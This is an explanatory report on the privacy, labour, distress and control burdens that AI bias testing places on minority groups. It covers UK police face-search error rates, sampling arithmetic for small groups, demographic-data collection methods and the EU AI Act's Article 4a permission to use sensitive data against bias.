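# The burdens that work against AI bias places on minority groups, and fair terms for involving them

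## Why measuring and correcting bias costs minority groups more

AI systems can treat social groups unequally. A chatbot may repeat a stereotype (an overgeneralised belief about a group), and a system that recognises faces or ranks job applicants may make more mistakes about one group than about another. Bias mitigation is any change to a system's data, training or outputs meant to reduce such faults. Finding and correcting these faults takes people's personal data, their time and sometimes their willingness to read offensive things about themselves. Minority groups (here, groups that bias work is meant to protect and that are either disadvantaged in society or small in the population or the data) often contribute more of these per person than other groups do.

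A face-search system that British police use shows how this happens. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people police have detained. Since 2013, officers have been able to submit a picture of an unknown person, such as a security camera image, and get a list of possible matches. They run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a bias test it commissioned in winter 2023.

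The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes that test. The laboratory, a government measurement institute, reused photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The photographs were taken in 2022 and used that year to test another company's software for London's Metropolitan Police. The laboratory compared them with about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally among Black, Asian and White people. Of the volunteers, 111 were Black, 98 Asian and 168 White. In the census of England and Wales, those groups make up 4.0%, 9.3% and 81.7% of the population. Relative to population size, more than 13 times as many Black people as White people volunteered.

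The purpose of the imbalance was to measure error rates in smaller groups more precisely. The software reports a match when the similarity between two faces passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match in 0.04% of cases for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers, rising to 9.9% for Black women. If the 401 volunteers had matched the census, only about 16 of them would have been Black. The standard error on the rate for Black volunteers would then have been about 4 percentage points instead of 1.5, making a rate of 5.5% hard to tell from zero.

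A false match endangers the stranger whose custody photograph appears in the search results, usually someone from the same group as the person in the submitted picture. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after a face search flagged him. The force later wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had compared the images themselves.

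### Two kinds of bias, and what it takes to find them

The face search is a case of unequal performance, in which a system serves or judges members of one group worse than others. Unequal allocation is a similar fault, as when software that screens job applications passes over qualified people from one group. Stereotyping is different because the fault lies in how a model's output portrays a group. Researchers call this a representational harm, and it can occur even when no member of the group is using the system. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question in which an Asian man and a Black man arrive at a courthouse and the model has to answer which of them uses drugs. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names the Black man is relying on a stereotype.

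Gallegos and colleagues divide representational from allocational harms differently. They class unequal performance, like stereotyping, as a representational harm, and reserve "allocational" for harms in the distribution of resources and opportunities. Dividing the two kinds by the data a tester needs is more useful for understanding who bears the burden.

Testers can often find stereotypes without knowing anything about users, including their ethnicity or religion. Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, put each of 171 social groups into twelve unfinished questions of the form "Why are [group]..." and had seven language models continue them. They then scored the continuations for refusal, toxicity, sentiment and regard. Falcon gave 162 toxic answers and Llama-2 gave one. Newer models have replaced those tested, which date from early 2024 or before,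 but the method still works. It requires human judgement because someone has to decide which groups to list and what counts as a stereotype, and automatic scoring usually relies on examples that people have labelled.

Unequal performance is harder to find without personal data. The standard method is disaggregated evaluation, which measures a system separately for each group and compares the results. Gallegos and colleagues write the target as

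$$|M(G) - M(G')| < \epsilon$$

where $M$ is some rate, such as accuracy or false matches, $G$ and $G'$ are two groups, and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap that the tester will accept. To compute $M(G)$ the tester normally has to know who is in $G$. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes the resulting bind for companies: they cannot check for equal treatment by race without data on race, which is legally sensitive and often missing, and which others could misuse.

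Correcting bias also requires data from people, and the amount depends on the method. A team can add training data, which means collecting more faces, voices or texts from the group. It can change the training objective to penalise gaps between groups, which generally requires a group label on each training record if the system judges people. Adjusting the model's outputs after training needs less data. For example, police can raise the match threshold of a face search without photographing anyone, but they need test results by group to know how far to raise it.

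### The sampling arithmetic

A hypothetical example shows why testers need so many people from a small group. A service has 200,000 users, of whom 1%, or 2,000, belong to a minority group. Its operator wants to know what share of users in each group get a satisfactory result, and has to ask them to find out.

Suppose the operator surveys 10,000 users at random. About 100 of them will be group members. If the true share is near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is

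$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

for a sample of $n$ people. That comes to about ±10 percentage points for the group and ±1 for everyone else. A service that works for 60% of other users and 50% of the group could easily pass this survey as fair.

To do better the operator has to sample the two populations separately. The number of people needed for a margin $m$ from a population of size $N$ is

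$$n = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0 - 1)/N}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{m^2}$$

The denominator is the finite-population correction. It lowers the required sample size when the sample includes much of the population, because less of the population is then unknown. For a margin of ±3 points, $n_0$ is about 1,067. The correction reduces this to about 700 for the group and hardly changes it for the others.

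| Margin for both populations | Group members needed, of 2,000 | Others needed, of 198,000 | Group member's chance of a request, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 92 (4.6%) | 96 (0.05%) | 95 times |
| ±5 points | 322 (16%) | 383 (0.19%) | 83 times |
| ±3 points | 696 (35%) | 1,061 (0.54%) | 65 times |
| ±1 point | 1,655 (83%) | 9,160 (4.6%) | 18 times |

This is because precision depends mainly on the number of people sampled and hardly at all on the size of the population. A group of 2,000 must therefore provide nearly as many respondents as a population of 198,000. The ratio in the last column falls as the margin tightens, but this doesn't ease the burden on the group, because at ±1 point the operator is already surveying most of its members.

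These figures are also optimistic. They hold only if everyone agrees to take part; if half decline, the operator has to approach 1,400 of the 2,000 group members to get 700 participants. They also cover only one test. A yearly test with a fresh sample would reach nearly three quarters of the group within three years, and under 2% of everyone else. Measuring women and men separately also requires more people. If the group is half women and half men, a margin of ±3 points for each sex requires testing about 52% of the whole group. The police test shows why separate rates might be useful, since the 5.5% rate for Black volunteers combined 9.9% for women with 0.4% for men.

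The operator could make the odds equal by surveying 35% of all users, but that would mean approaching 70,000 people instead of about 1,750, and the minority group would still give as much as before.

Bias is also harder to measure when errors are rare, because the evidence consists of only a few cases. In Essex, researchers had 188 actors walk past live police cameras, and the system misidentified six of them, Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Four of the six were Black, though only a quarter of the actors were. If errors fell at random, at least four of six would be Black about 4% of the time. The figure for at least three of six is 17%, which few statisticians would consider evidence of bias. The conclusion about false matches therefore depends on one person, and making it more certain would take many more Black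 participants.

### Four burdens

Here, "burden" means a harm that work against AI bias causes a person. The four burdens are lost privacy, unpaid or underpaid work, distress, and lost control over how one's group is described.

Work is the easiest burden to count. If the survey in the example takes 20 minutes, achieving a margin of ±3 points takes about seven minutes per group member, averaged over all 2,000, and about six seconds per other user. Distress arises mostly when people have to judge stereotypes. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026) notes that its annotators, who included the authors, had to read extremely explicit racist material. People who deliberately provoke models into producing such material are exposed to it too.

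Loss of control is a less tangible burden. Whoever runs a test chooses the categories and decides what happens to the data. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) points out that standard fairness datasets, including the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS, hold sensitive facts about people who never consented to be subjects of fairness research. In the police test, the 401 volunteers did consent, but the test also used photographs of people in custody. Even well-meant protection can take control away. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups*, a review by Sannon and Forte (2022), cites a Canadian government decision to destroy records of colonial abuse to protect the privacy of the Indigenous people in them, which also erased the evidence of what had happened to them.

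The same privacy breach can do more harm to people in minority groups than to others. Sannon and Forte reviewed 2,823 papers on privacy from 2010 to 2020 and found 88 that dealt with marginalised people. These studies suggest several reasons for the unequal harm. One is that people may be penalised for the fact that is exposed. A person whose HIV status becomes public may lose relationships or face discrimination, while most people's health records would not expose them to anything comparable. A leak about someone's sexual tastes is embarrassing, and it can also bring harassment if those tastes are stigmatised. For the child of undocumented immigrants, a disclosure about immigration status carries the threat of deportation.

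Protecting their privacy is also harder for people in minority groups. One trans man who was raising money online for surgery spent a whole day blocking about 600 people connected to his family. Some South African phone users knew about privacy settings but could not afford the mobile data to reach them. In Bangladesh, almost half the participants in one study said that locking an app on a shared phone might make their partner suspicious. People often cannot avoid sharing information, since poor people must identify themselves to get state benefits. When gay or trans parents disclose something about themselves, they may also expose their children and former partners.

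This evidence shows how the harm arises much better than it shows how large the harm is. About four fifths of the 88 studies used qualitative methods, mainly interviews, which do not measure how much worse a breach is for one group than for another. Disability was the main subject of 28 papers, but race and ethnicity were the main subject of only two, so there is little support for claims about the trait at issue in the police test.

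A breach may also be more likely for small groups. Membership inference is an attack that works out from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in its training data. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that the smallest subpopulations were the most exposed to this attack across all the datasets and models it covered. Members of small groups may therefore be more likely to be asked for data, more likely to be recognisable in the resulting model, and worse off if that happens. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* counts privacy exposure as a harm when it compares groups, but warns that someone could use this approach to present privacy exposure as partly offsetting a gap in outcomes, when the two are separate harms.

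### The cost of going unmeasured

If a team spared a group all four burdens by not involving it, the bias would remain and fewer people would be able to notice it. Someone whom a face search wrongly flags sees only their own arrest or questioning. The pattern appears only when someone compares error rates across groups. For the police database, the test that produced firm figures began a decade after the system did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that even it, the data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only in the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

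A group's own caution can have the same effect. *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses* (2025) describes people who hesitate, for understandable reasons, to give their ethnicity to online services, and warns that the resulting gaps in records can impede work against discrimination. Technical privacy protections can also have this effect. According to *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (2022), a workshop report, suppressing small counts may hide rare diagnoses completely, and differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness to results, reduces accuracy more for small populations in percentage terms. In the invented service, noise that shifts a count by 20 people is equal to 1% of the minority group but 0.01% of everyone else.

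The police test also left people out. Twenty-four of the 401 volunteers described themselves as mixed or of another ethnicity. They gave their photographs like the rest, but the laboratory published no separate error rates for them because it compared only the three largest groups.

How much a group benefits from being measured depends on what others do with the result. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The measurement did help in choosing replacement software, which has settings at which performance does not vary significantly between groups, according to a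 second Home Office *Summary* (2025). But *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that in November 2026 police inspectors still found the search algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

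## Deciding whether a test needs data about people's group membership

Before collecting data, a team should work out whether its test requires knowing any real person's group. A test of how well a system serves people usually does, but a test for stereotypes often doesn't. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the American civil-liberties organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, similarly distinguishes disparities among real people from disparities in representations, meaning the words and pictures a system uses to depict a group. For example, anyone can run an image search for "CEO" and see whether it returns mostly men.

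### Tests that need no user data

The usual way to test representations is to change only the group in a prompt. A tester writes a request, makes copies that are identical except for a group word or a typical name, and scores the model's answers. Over $n$ requests, the average gap between groups $g$ and $g'$ is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(x_i, g) - s(x_i, g')\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the text that stays the same and $s$ is the score, for example 1 if the model recommends a job interview and 0 if it doesn't. Everything else is constant, so a value of $D$ clearly different from zero must come from the word or name that changed. The sampling problem described earlier disappears, because a group of 2,000 people needs the same number of prompts as a group of 200 million, and its members don't have to supply any of them.

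Bogen describes several tests of this kind. Anthropic researchers had language models write prompts about decisions, then checked whether Claude 2.0's answers changed when the demographic traits in the prompts changed. Meta researchers assembled more than 500 descriptive terms covering 13 kinds of trait, partly from public suggestions. Journalists at Rest of World generated 3,000 images from prompts that named countries, and recorded the apparent age, clothing and wealth of the people in them.

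These tests cover only the groups and phrases that their makers think of. If a language model writes the prompts, its biases mix with those of the model being tested. Users also seldom say which group they belong to. A chatbot could give identical answers about "a Deaf applicant" and "a hearing applicant" and still misread the written English of someone whose first language is a sign language. Detecting this problem requires text written by such people.

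### A menu for questions about people

Asking people for their group is only one of the options in Bogen's guide. The table sets the main ones beside the prompt tests.

| Method | What it can reveal | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Gaps between groups as members describe themselves | Everyone who answers |
| Observing or inferring | Gaps by perceived or probable group, for nearly everyone in the data | Everyone in the data, often without their knowledge |
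| Surrogate characteristics, such as neighbourhood or language | Gaps between places or kinds of user | Nobody gets a group label, but the result may stigmatise a place |
| Auxiliary datasets | Gaps by the group that another organisation recorded | People in both files, who gave the information for another purpose |
| Cohort discovery | Clusters of people whom the system serves badly | People whose usage the team analyses, without group labels |
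| Keywords and invented profiles | Changes in output when only the group changes | No users, though annotators may have to read offensive output |

Bogen reports that experts strongly recommend asking people which groups they belong to. Observation can be the better choice when the discrimination depends on appearance. Airbnb, for example, wanted to know whether hosts accepted guests unequally by race. Because hosts react to what they see, it had an outside partner record the race that some users appeared to be. Sexuality, gender identity and some disabilities are not visible in this way. Guessing them can out people, and even a wrong guess can stigmatize them.

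Surrogate characteristics spare people a label but shrink the gap that the team is looking for. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants from a minority group and 60% of everyone else. Where the group makes up 70% of applicants, the overall approval rate is 53%, and where it makes up 10%, the rate is 59%. Comparing the two neighbourhoods shows a gap of 6 points instead of 10. If applicants are otherwise alike,

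$$\text{gap between places} = (p_1 - p_2) \times \text{gap between groups}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the group's shares of applicants in the two places. The method therefore works best for segregated groups, and for a group that lives evenly spread across a country it finds nothing. The conclusion also has to stay with the places: bias against applicants from majority-Black areas is not the same finding as bias against Black applicants.

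Auxiliary datasets allow comparisons by group without a new survey. For example, the US Treasury and Stanford researchers matched some tax records with North Carolina's voter rolls, which include race, to check a method of inferring race. Matching usually relies on names and addresses, and can fail more often for people with hyphenated surnames or from communities where many people share the same few names. Bogen advises companies and governments not to buy sensitive data from data brokers.

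Cohort discovery lets a team find clusters of bad results and improve service for the worst one without identifying the people in it. Amazon researchers, for example, grouped Alexa users by the assistant's predicted performance for them. However, clustering can produce unstable or meaningless groups, and it can't show whether a system disadvantages a legally protected group.

Sometimes the cause of an error is enough to identify the people it hurts. In 2021, Instagram wrongly linked posts about the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem to an organisation with a similar name on Meta's list of dangerous organisations. An assessor didn't need to know any user's ethnicity to conclude from Meta's data that the mistake had probably harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression.

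### The case for collecting

Many gaps have no such visible cause. The argument for collecting group data is then that "there is no fairness without awareness", a phrase that the policy brief *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (2023), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, takes from the research literature.

The US Privacy Act of 1974 limits federal agencies to the personal information they need for their work and restricts sharing between them. In January 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served different groups equally. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023) analysed the 25 available plans that agencies filed in response in their brief, *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*. In 21 of the plans, agencies named a lack of demographic data as an obstacle, and 13 of the 25 had at most a partial or generic description of how the agency would get more. The gaps in the records existed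 long before the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Gupta and colleagues also examined ten large agencies and found none that systematically collected demographic data linked to how its programmes performed. The housing department had such data on people who received disaster grants but not on those it turned down, so nobody could check whether it rejected some groups more often. A shortage of data didn't stop officials from labelling people. Until the early 2020s, when food-stamp applicants didn't state their race, staff recorded it by looking at them.

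Companies have similar gaps. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or on the rules for using demographic data. Most were at technology companies and in the United States. Almost all said that getting access to such data was a significant barrier. Nearly every company that gathered its own data had users' age and gender and often used them to look for bias. Few interviewees outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had direct access to data on race. One said that their company put gender first "because we can do something about that". Missing data therefore affects which biases a team looks for.

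A healthcare interviewee described a model that predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material about sepsis, which they could address without changing the model. If they had deleted the language field for the sake of fairness or privacy, they would have missed this cause.

Companies lacked data partly out of concern for minority groups and partly out of fear of lawsuits. Interviewees told Andrus and colleagues of fears that a company could be sued if it found discrimination without a clear plan to fix it. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that some agencies and private firms resisted collecting data because a finding of bias might embarrass them or get them sued. An appeal to privacy deserves less weight from an organisation that the test could embarrass than from the people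 in the data.

When one social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves to make search results more diverse, the consensus was no, because users suspected that the company would then decide for them what to hide. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, argue that fairness shouldn't automatically outrank privacy, since past discrimination gives disadvantaged groups reason to distrust anyone who asks for their data.

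### The case against collecting

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe what people risk when they answer questions about their group membership. For individuals, one risk is the exposure described earlier, which can lead to discrimination or deportation. Leaving immigration status out of a person's record may not help, because someone can estimate it from their country of birth and language.

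Miscategorisation is a different kind of harm. A form may offer no category that fits, which can feel like a rejection, or it may record the wrong aspect of identity. If someone describes themselves as mixed but strangers see them as Black, a test based on self-description can miss the discrimination they face.

People's data may also be used for a purpose they never agreed to. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. It was trained on prisoners' demographic and criminal records. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to decide who could leave prison for home confinement during the pandemic.

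Other risks fall on the whole group. Data from volunteers lets a company or government draw conclusions about people like them, which can weaken the privacy of members who refused to take part. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of US immigration authorities, who bought phone-location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

Data can also misrepresent a group. A category as broad as "Asian American and Pacific Islander" hides disadvantaged communities within it. Even with better categories, readers may attribute a gap in outcomes to the group's behaviour when it reflects how institutions treat the group. Arrest records are a common example, since they partly measure where police make arrests.

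Finally, a group can lose its say over what counts as unfair, because whoever holds the data chooses how to measure unfairness. Insurers used statistics to win acceptance for "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk, and used that idea to justify charging people more for traits they can't change. A company could similarly adjust a system until it passes the company's own test, then advertise it as fair.

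Andrus and Villeneuve argue from examples and don't estimate how often these harms occur, so one can't tell from their list whether a particular test would do more harm than good. The list is more useful for choosing protections. They point out that encryption and anonymisation reduce exposure and some kinds of misuse but don't address bad categories or the loss of control. Those two problems also arise in prompt tests, because the people who make the tests choose the groups.

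### When officials turn records against a group

In the best-known American example, the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in 1942 for areas as small as city blocks. The counts helped the army remove more than 110,000 people from the West Coast and confine them in camps. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, who studied the bureau's wartime records, later found that in 1943 it also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. People had answered the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality, which Congress suspended in 1942. Legal protections for data can therefore be withdrawn after people have provided it, and even counts without names can be enough to harm a group that lives close together.

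US agencies have recently put other records to new uses. Officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, improperly shared data about millions of people with the immigration agency ICE. Citing court filings, Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that ICE then shared the data with Palantir, an analytics company. A federal judge has limited the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, but according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, he had to order the government and 22 states to agree on what the limit covers.

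The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, adopted a policy that let it share thousands of taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities. An appeals court upheld a block on the policy in September 2026 (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The ruling was unanimous, and a lower court had imposed the block in November 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The IRS doesn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so the case shows that leaving group labels out of a file does not make it harmless.

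An agency may also demand a list of group members to protect them. During an investigation into antisemitism in 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against job discrimination, subpoenaed the University of Pennsylvania for names and contact details of Jewish faculty and students. A judge ordered the university to comply, but the commission dropped the demand in July 2026 (Wiessner, 2026, *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names*). A faculty group then got the judge's order vacated on appeal (Unglesbee, 2026, *AAUP gets order over Jewish employee records at Penn ‘off the books’*).

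None of these records came from a bias test, but a company that asks users for their religion or ethnicity to run one creates the same kind of list. A court or a new owner may later decide that the list can be used for something else.

### Four questions to ask before collecting

These arguments suggest a procedure for a team that is considering a test.

1. **Should anyone build or use the system?** For many systems prone to bias, Andrus and Villeneuve argue, the greater harm may be deployment itself, and collecting demographic data would draw attention away from it. If the answer is no, the team needs no data.
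2. **What would the team do with the result?** Andrus and colleagues recommend that an organisation set a clear goal and empower the relevant teams before it collects anything. In practice, the team could write down how large a gap would trigger a change and who has the authority to make it. The British police chiefs who raised their face-search threshold and then lowered it again show why the authority matters.
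3. **Would a less intrusive test lead to the same action?** If a prompt test already shows a fault that the team must fix, it can fix the fault before asking anyone for data.
4. **Who could misuse the data?** The list should include people who don't hold the data yet, such as a future owner or a government with a subpoena. Some interviewees in the study by Andrus and colleagues doubted that their own companies would keep fairness data away from other uses.

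Suppose a company has decided that its chatbot is worth offering, and wants to know whether it repeats stereotypes about Roma people so that it can retrain the model if it does. The company can write 500 requests for stories, references and advice, change only the group named in them, and repeat the test after retraining. No user has to reveal their ethnicity, and the prompts would be of little use to anyone hostile. The remaining burden falls on the people who judge the answers, and Roma people should have a say in what counts as a stereotype. If the company instead wants to know whether Roma users get worse help than others, prompts about Roma people won't measure that. Before asking users about their ethnicity, it could try requests written in Romani.

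The decision is harder for software that selects job applicants for interview. If the employer has no evidence that the software picks better workers, it should stop there, because equal selection rates wouldn't make the software worth using. If it does have evidence, it can submit invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Any difference in how the software treats them is a fault to fix at once. Equal treatment in this test wouldn't rule out bias, because the software might still mark people down for a career break or for the college they attended. To check for that, the employer has to compare real selection rates between groups, which requires data on the group membership of everyone who applied, including those it rejected.

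Suppose 2,000 people apply, 30 of them from a minority group. The software selects 6 of the 30 (20%) and 591 of the other 1,970 (30%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. But software that gave every applicant a 30% chance would still select six or fewer of the 30 about 16% of the time, and two more selections would have raised the ratio above 0.8. Bogen notes that New York City's law on automated hiring tools lets auditors exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data, so an audit could leave this group out.

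One round of applications would therefore put 30 people on a list without settling the question. Four rounds with the same rates would reduce the 16% to about 1%, which is strong enough evidence to act on. If the law allows it, the employer could plan for several rounds from the start and give the answers to a separate compliance team. At some American lenders, such a team already tests each model and returns those it finds discriminatory, and the engineers never see anyone's race. The employer's team could then delete the individual answers and keep the totals, so there would be no names to hand over if the records were later subpoenaed.

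## When the law allows sensitive data to be used against bias

A team in the European Union that decides it needs group data must also find legal permission to use it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans most uses of sensitive data unless an exception applies. The ban, in Article 9, covers data about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

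Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can compare its results for women and men on the ordinary grounds that the GDPR requires for any personal data. The ban does cover guesses about a listed trait. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that a partner's name falls under the ban because it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by estimating people's ethnicity from their surnames.

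Article 9 has ten exceptions, and two matter most for bias tests. One is explicit consent, which has to be freely given. Job applicants who suspect that a refusal will count against them aren't choosing freely, so regulators are wary of consent in hiring. The other is "substantial public interest", which requires an EU or national law that provides for the use and contains safeguards, so an organisation can't rely on its own claim that a bias test serves the public. The EU's AI Act now has such a provision for nearly everyone who develops or uses AI.

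### How the permission widened

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps decide who gets benefits. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use it. Article 10(5) of the original act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data against bias. That permission was due to start on 2 August 2026 for recruitment tools and similar uses. Before it did, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader permission, Article 4a.

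In the preamble, the lawmakers argued that finding and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. Bias can also come from what a deployer does with a system, and it can do serious harm in systems that the act doesn't class as high-risk. Their example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which can keep some groups from getting public services.

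The European Commission's draft of November 2025 would have widened the permission to use sensitive data and loosened the standard for using it. The use would have had to be only "necessary", where Article 10(5) had required it to be "strictly necessary". *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Commission did no impact assessment, on the grounds that its amendments were technical. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, welcomed the wider permission. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to extending it to all AI systems, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted the "strictly necessary" standard restored.

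Member state governments restored the requirement of strict necessity in their negotiating position of 13 March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament also included the stricter wording in its position, which it adopted by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The final text applies the requirement to everyone who relies on Article 4a.

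### What Article 4a requires

The article's first paragraph covers providers of high-risk systems. Its second covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, including chatbots. The second paragraph also requires that the bias be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It gives special weight to feedback loops, such as when a company retrains hiring software on the software's own past choices.

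It is unclear whether a chatbot that writes stereotyped stories would meet this test. This usually won't matter, because prompt tests don't need users' sensitive data. However, people must judge the chatbot's answers, and recording that a judge is Roma or Muslim is a use of sensitive data. Explicit consent suits that situation better, provided people can decline to state their group and still get the work.

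Researchers, journalists and community groups who neither develop nor use a system can't rely on Article 4a. They need another exception, such as consent or the GDPR's provision for research.

The regulation doesn't define **strict necessity**, but a team should be able to explain why it needs data on this trait, in this much detail, from this many people. In the earlier sampling example, a margin of error of ±10 percentage points required 92 members of the minority group, and a margin of ±3 required 696. A company that would change its system only for a gap of 20 points would struggle to justify the larger sample. A sample that is too small is also hard to justify, because its members give up some privacy for a test too imprecise to be useful.

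A team may use sensitive data only if it can't address bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Synthetic data are artificial records, often generated to resemble real ones. If they are good enough, no real person has to be exposed. For example, a team can use invented CVs to test whether hiring software reacts to the name of a disability charity.

The limits of synthetic records matter most for small groups. If a team generates 3,000 artificial applicants from the records of 30 real ones, it still has evidence about only 30 people, and any quirks among them will carry over into the artificial records. Generating those records also means processing the 30 people's sensitive data. Anonymisation is difficult for small groups too, because removing names may not hide the identity of the only deaf applicant in a small town. The word "effectively" means that a team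 doesn't have to accept a substitute that would miss the bias.

The team must put technical limits on reuse, so that a file collected for a bias test can't easily be used for marketing or personnel decisions. It must also use state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data, and the organisation must control and document their access.

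Article 4a bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. This would rule out selling the file or sharing it with a partner company. It may also rule out some useful arrangements, such as Airbnb's use of an outside partner to record users' apparent race. The GDPR distinguishes a contractor who only follows instructions from a third party, but Article 4a refers to "other parties" and doesn't say whether such a contractor is one. A company that wants an independent audit may have to make the auditor work under the company's own controls, or provide only totals.

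The team must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This is the best protection against the later misuse described in the previous section, but it means the team has to ask for the data again if it wants to check whether the correction lasted. If a test finds no bias, the data can be kept until the retention period ends, and the organisation usually sets that period itself.

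**Records.** Finally, the team must write down why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data wouldn't do. These reasons go into the records that the GDPR already requires organisations to keep. Regulators can demand to see those records, but the people whose data was used have no general right to see them.

These conditions apply in addition to the rest of the GDPR. A team still needs one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, and it normally has to tell people what it is doing with their data.

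### A permission without a duty

Article 4a lets organisations use sensitive data to look for bias, but doesn't require them to look for it. The text states this explicitly for deployers and for systems that aren't high-risk. The duty to examine training and test data for bias comes from Article 10. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the 2026 regulation postponed it.

| Who | May use sensitive data under Article 4a | Must examine data for bias under Article 10 |
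|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment or credit | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
| Providers of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Yes | From 2 August 2028 |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, if the bias is serious enough | No |
| Providers and deployers of other AI | Yes, if the bias is serious enough | No |

Lawmakers deliberately started the permission early so that providers of high-risk systems could prepare. For recruitment tools, it starts about 16 months before the high-risk rules apply. The gap may be much longer for a product already on sale, because the rules will apply to systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly. Further copies of the same model can also be sold without meeting the rules, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended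 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Under equality law, an employer whose software unfairly screens out disabled people can be liable today, whatever the AI Act's timetable. But a rejected applicant who wants to bring a case needs evidence of the pattern, and the act does not yet require anyone to produce it.

### The objections and the final text

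Two of the three main critiques came from bodies that accepted the basic idea. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), issued in January, supports the extension in principle. It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies accepted that using sensitive data creates risks for the people concerned, but pointed out that uncorrected bias may put many more people at risk once a system is in use.

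Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and national human-rights institutions, also endorsed the extension in general terms in a joint statement of 12 March 2026. The statement accompanies *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a letter to the Dutch Senate from the Dutch human-rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

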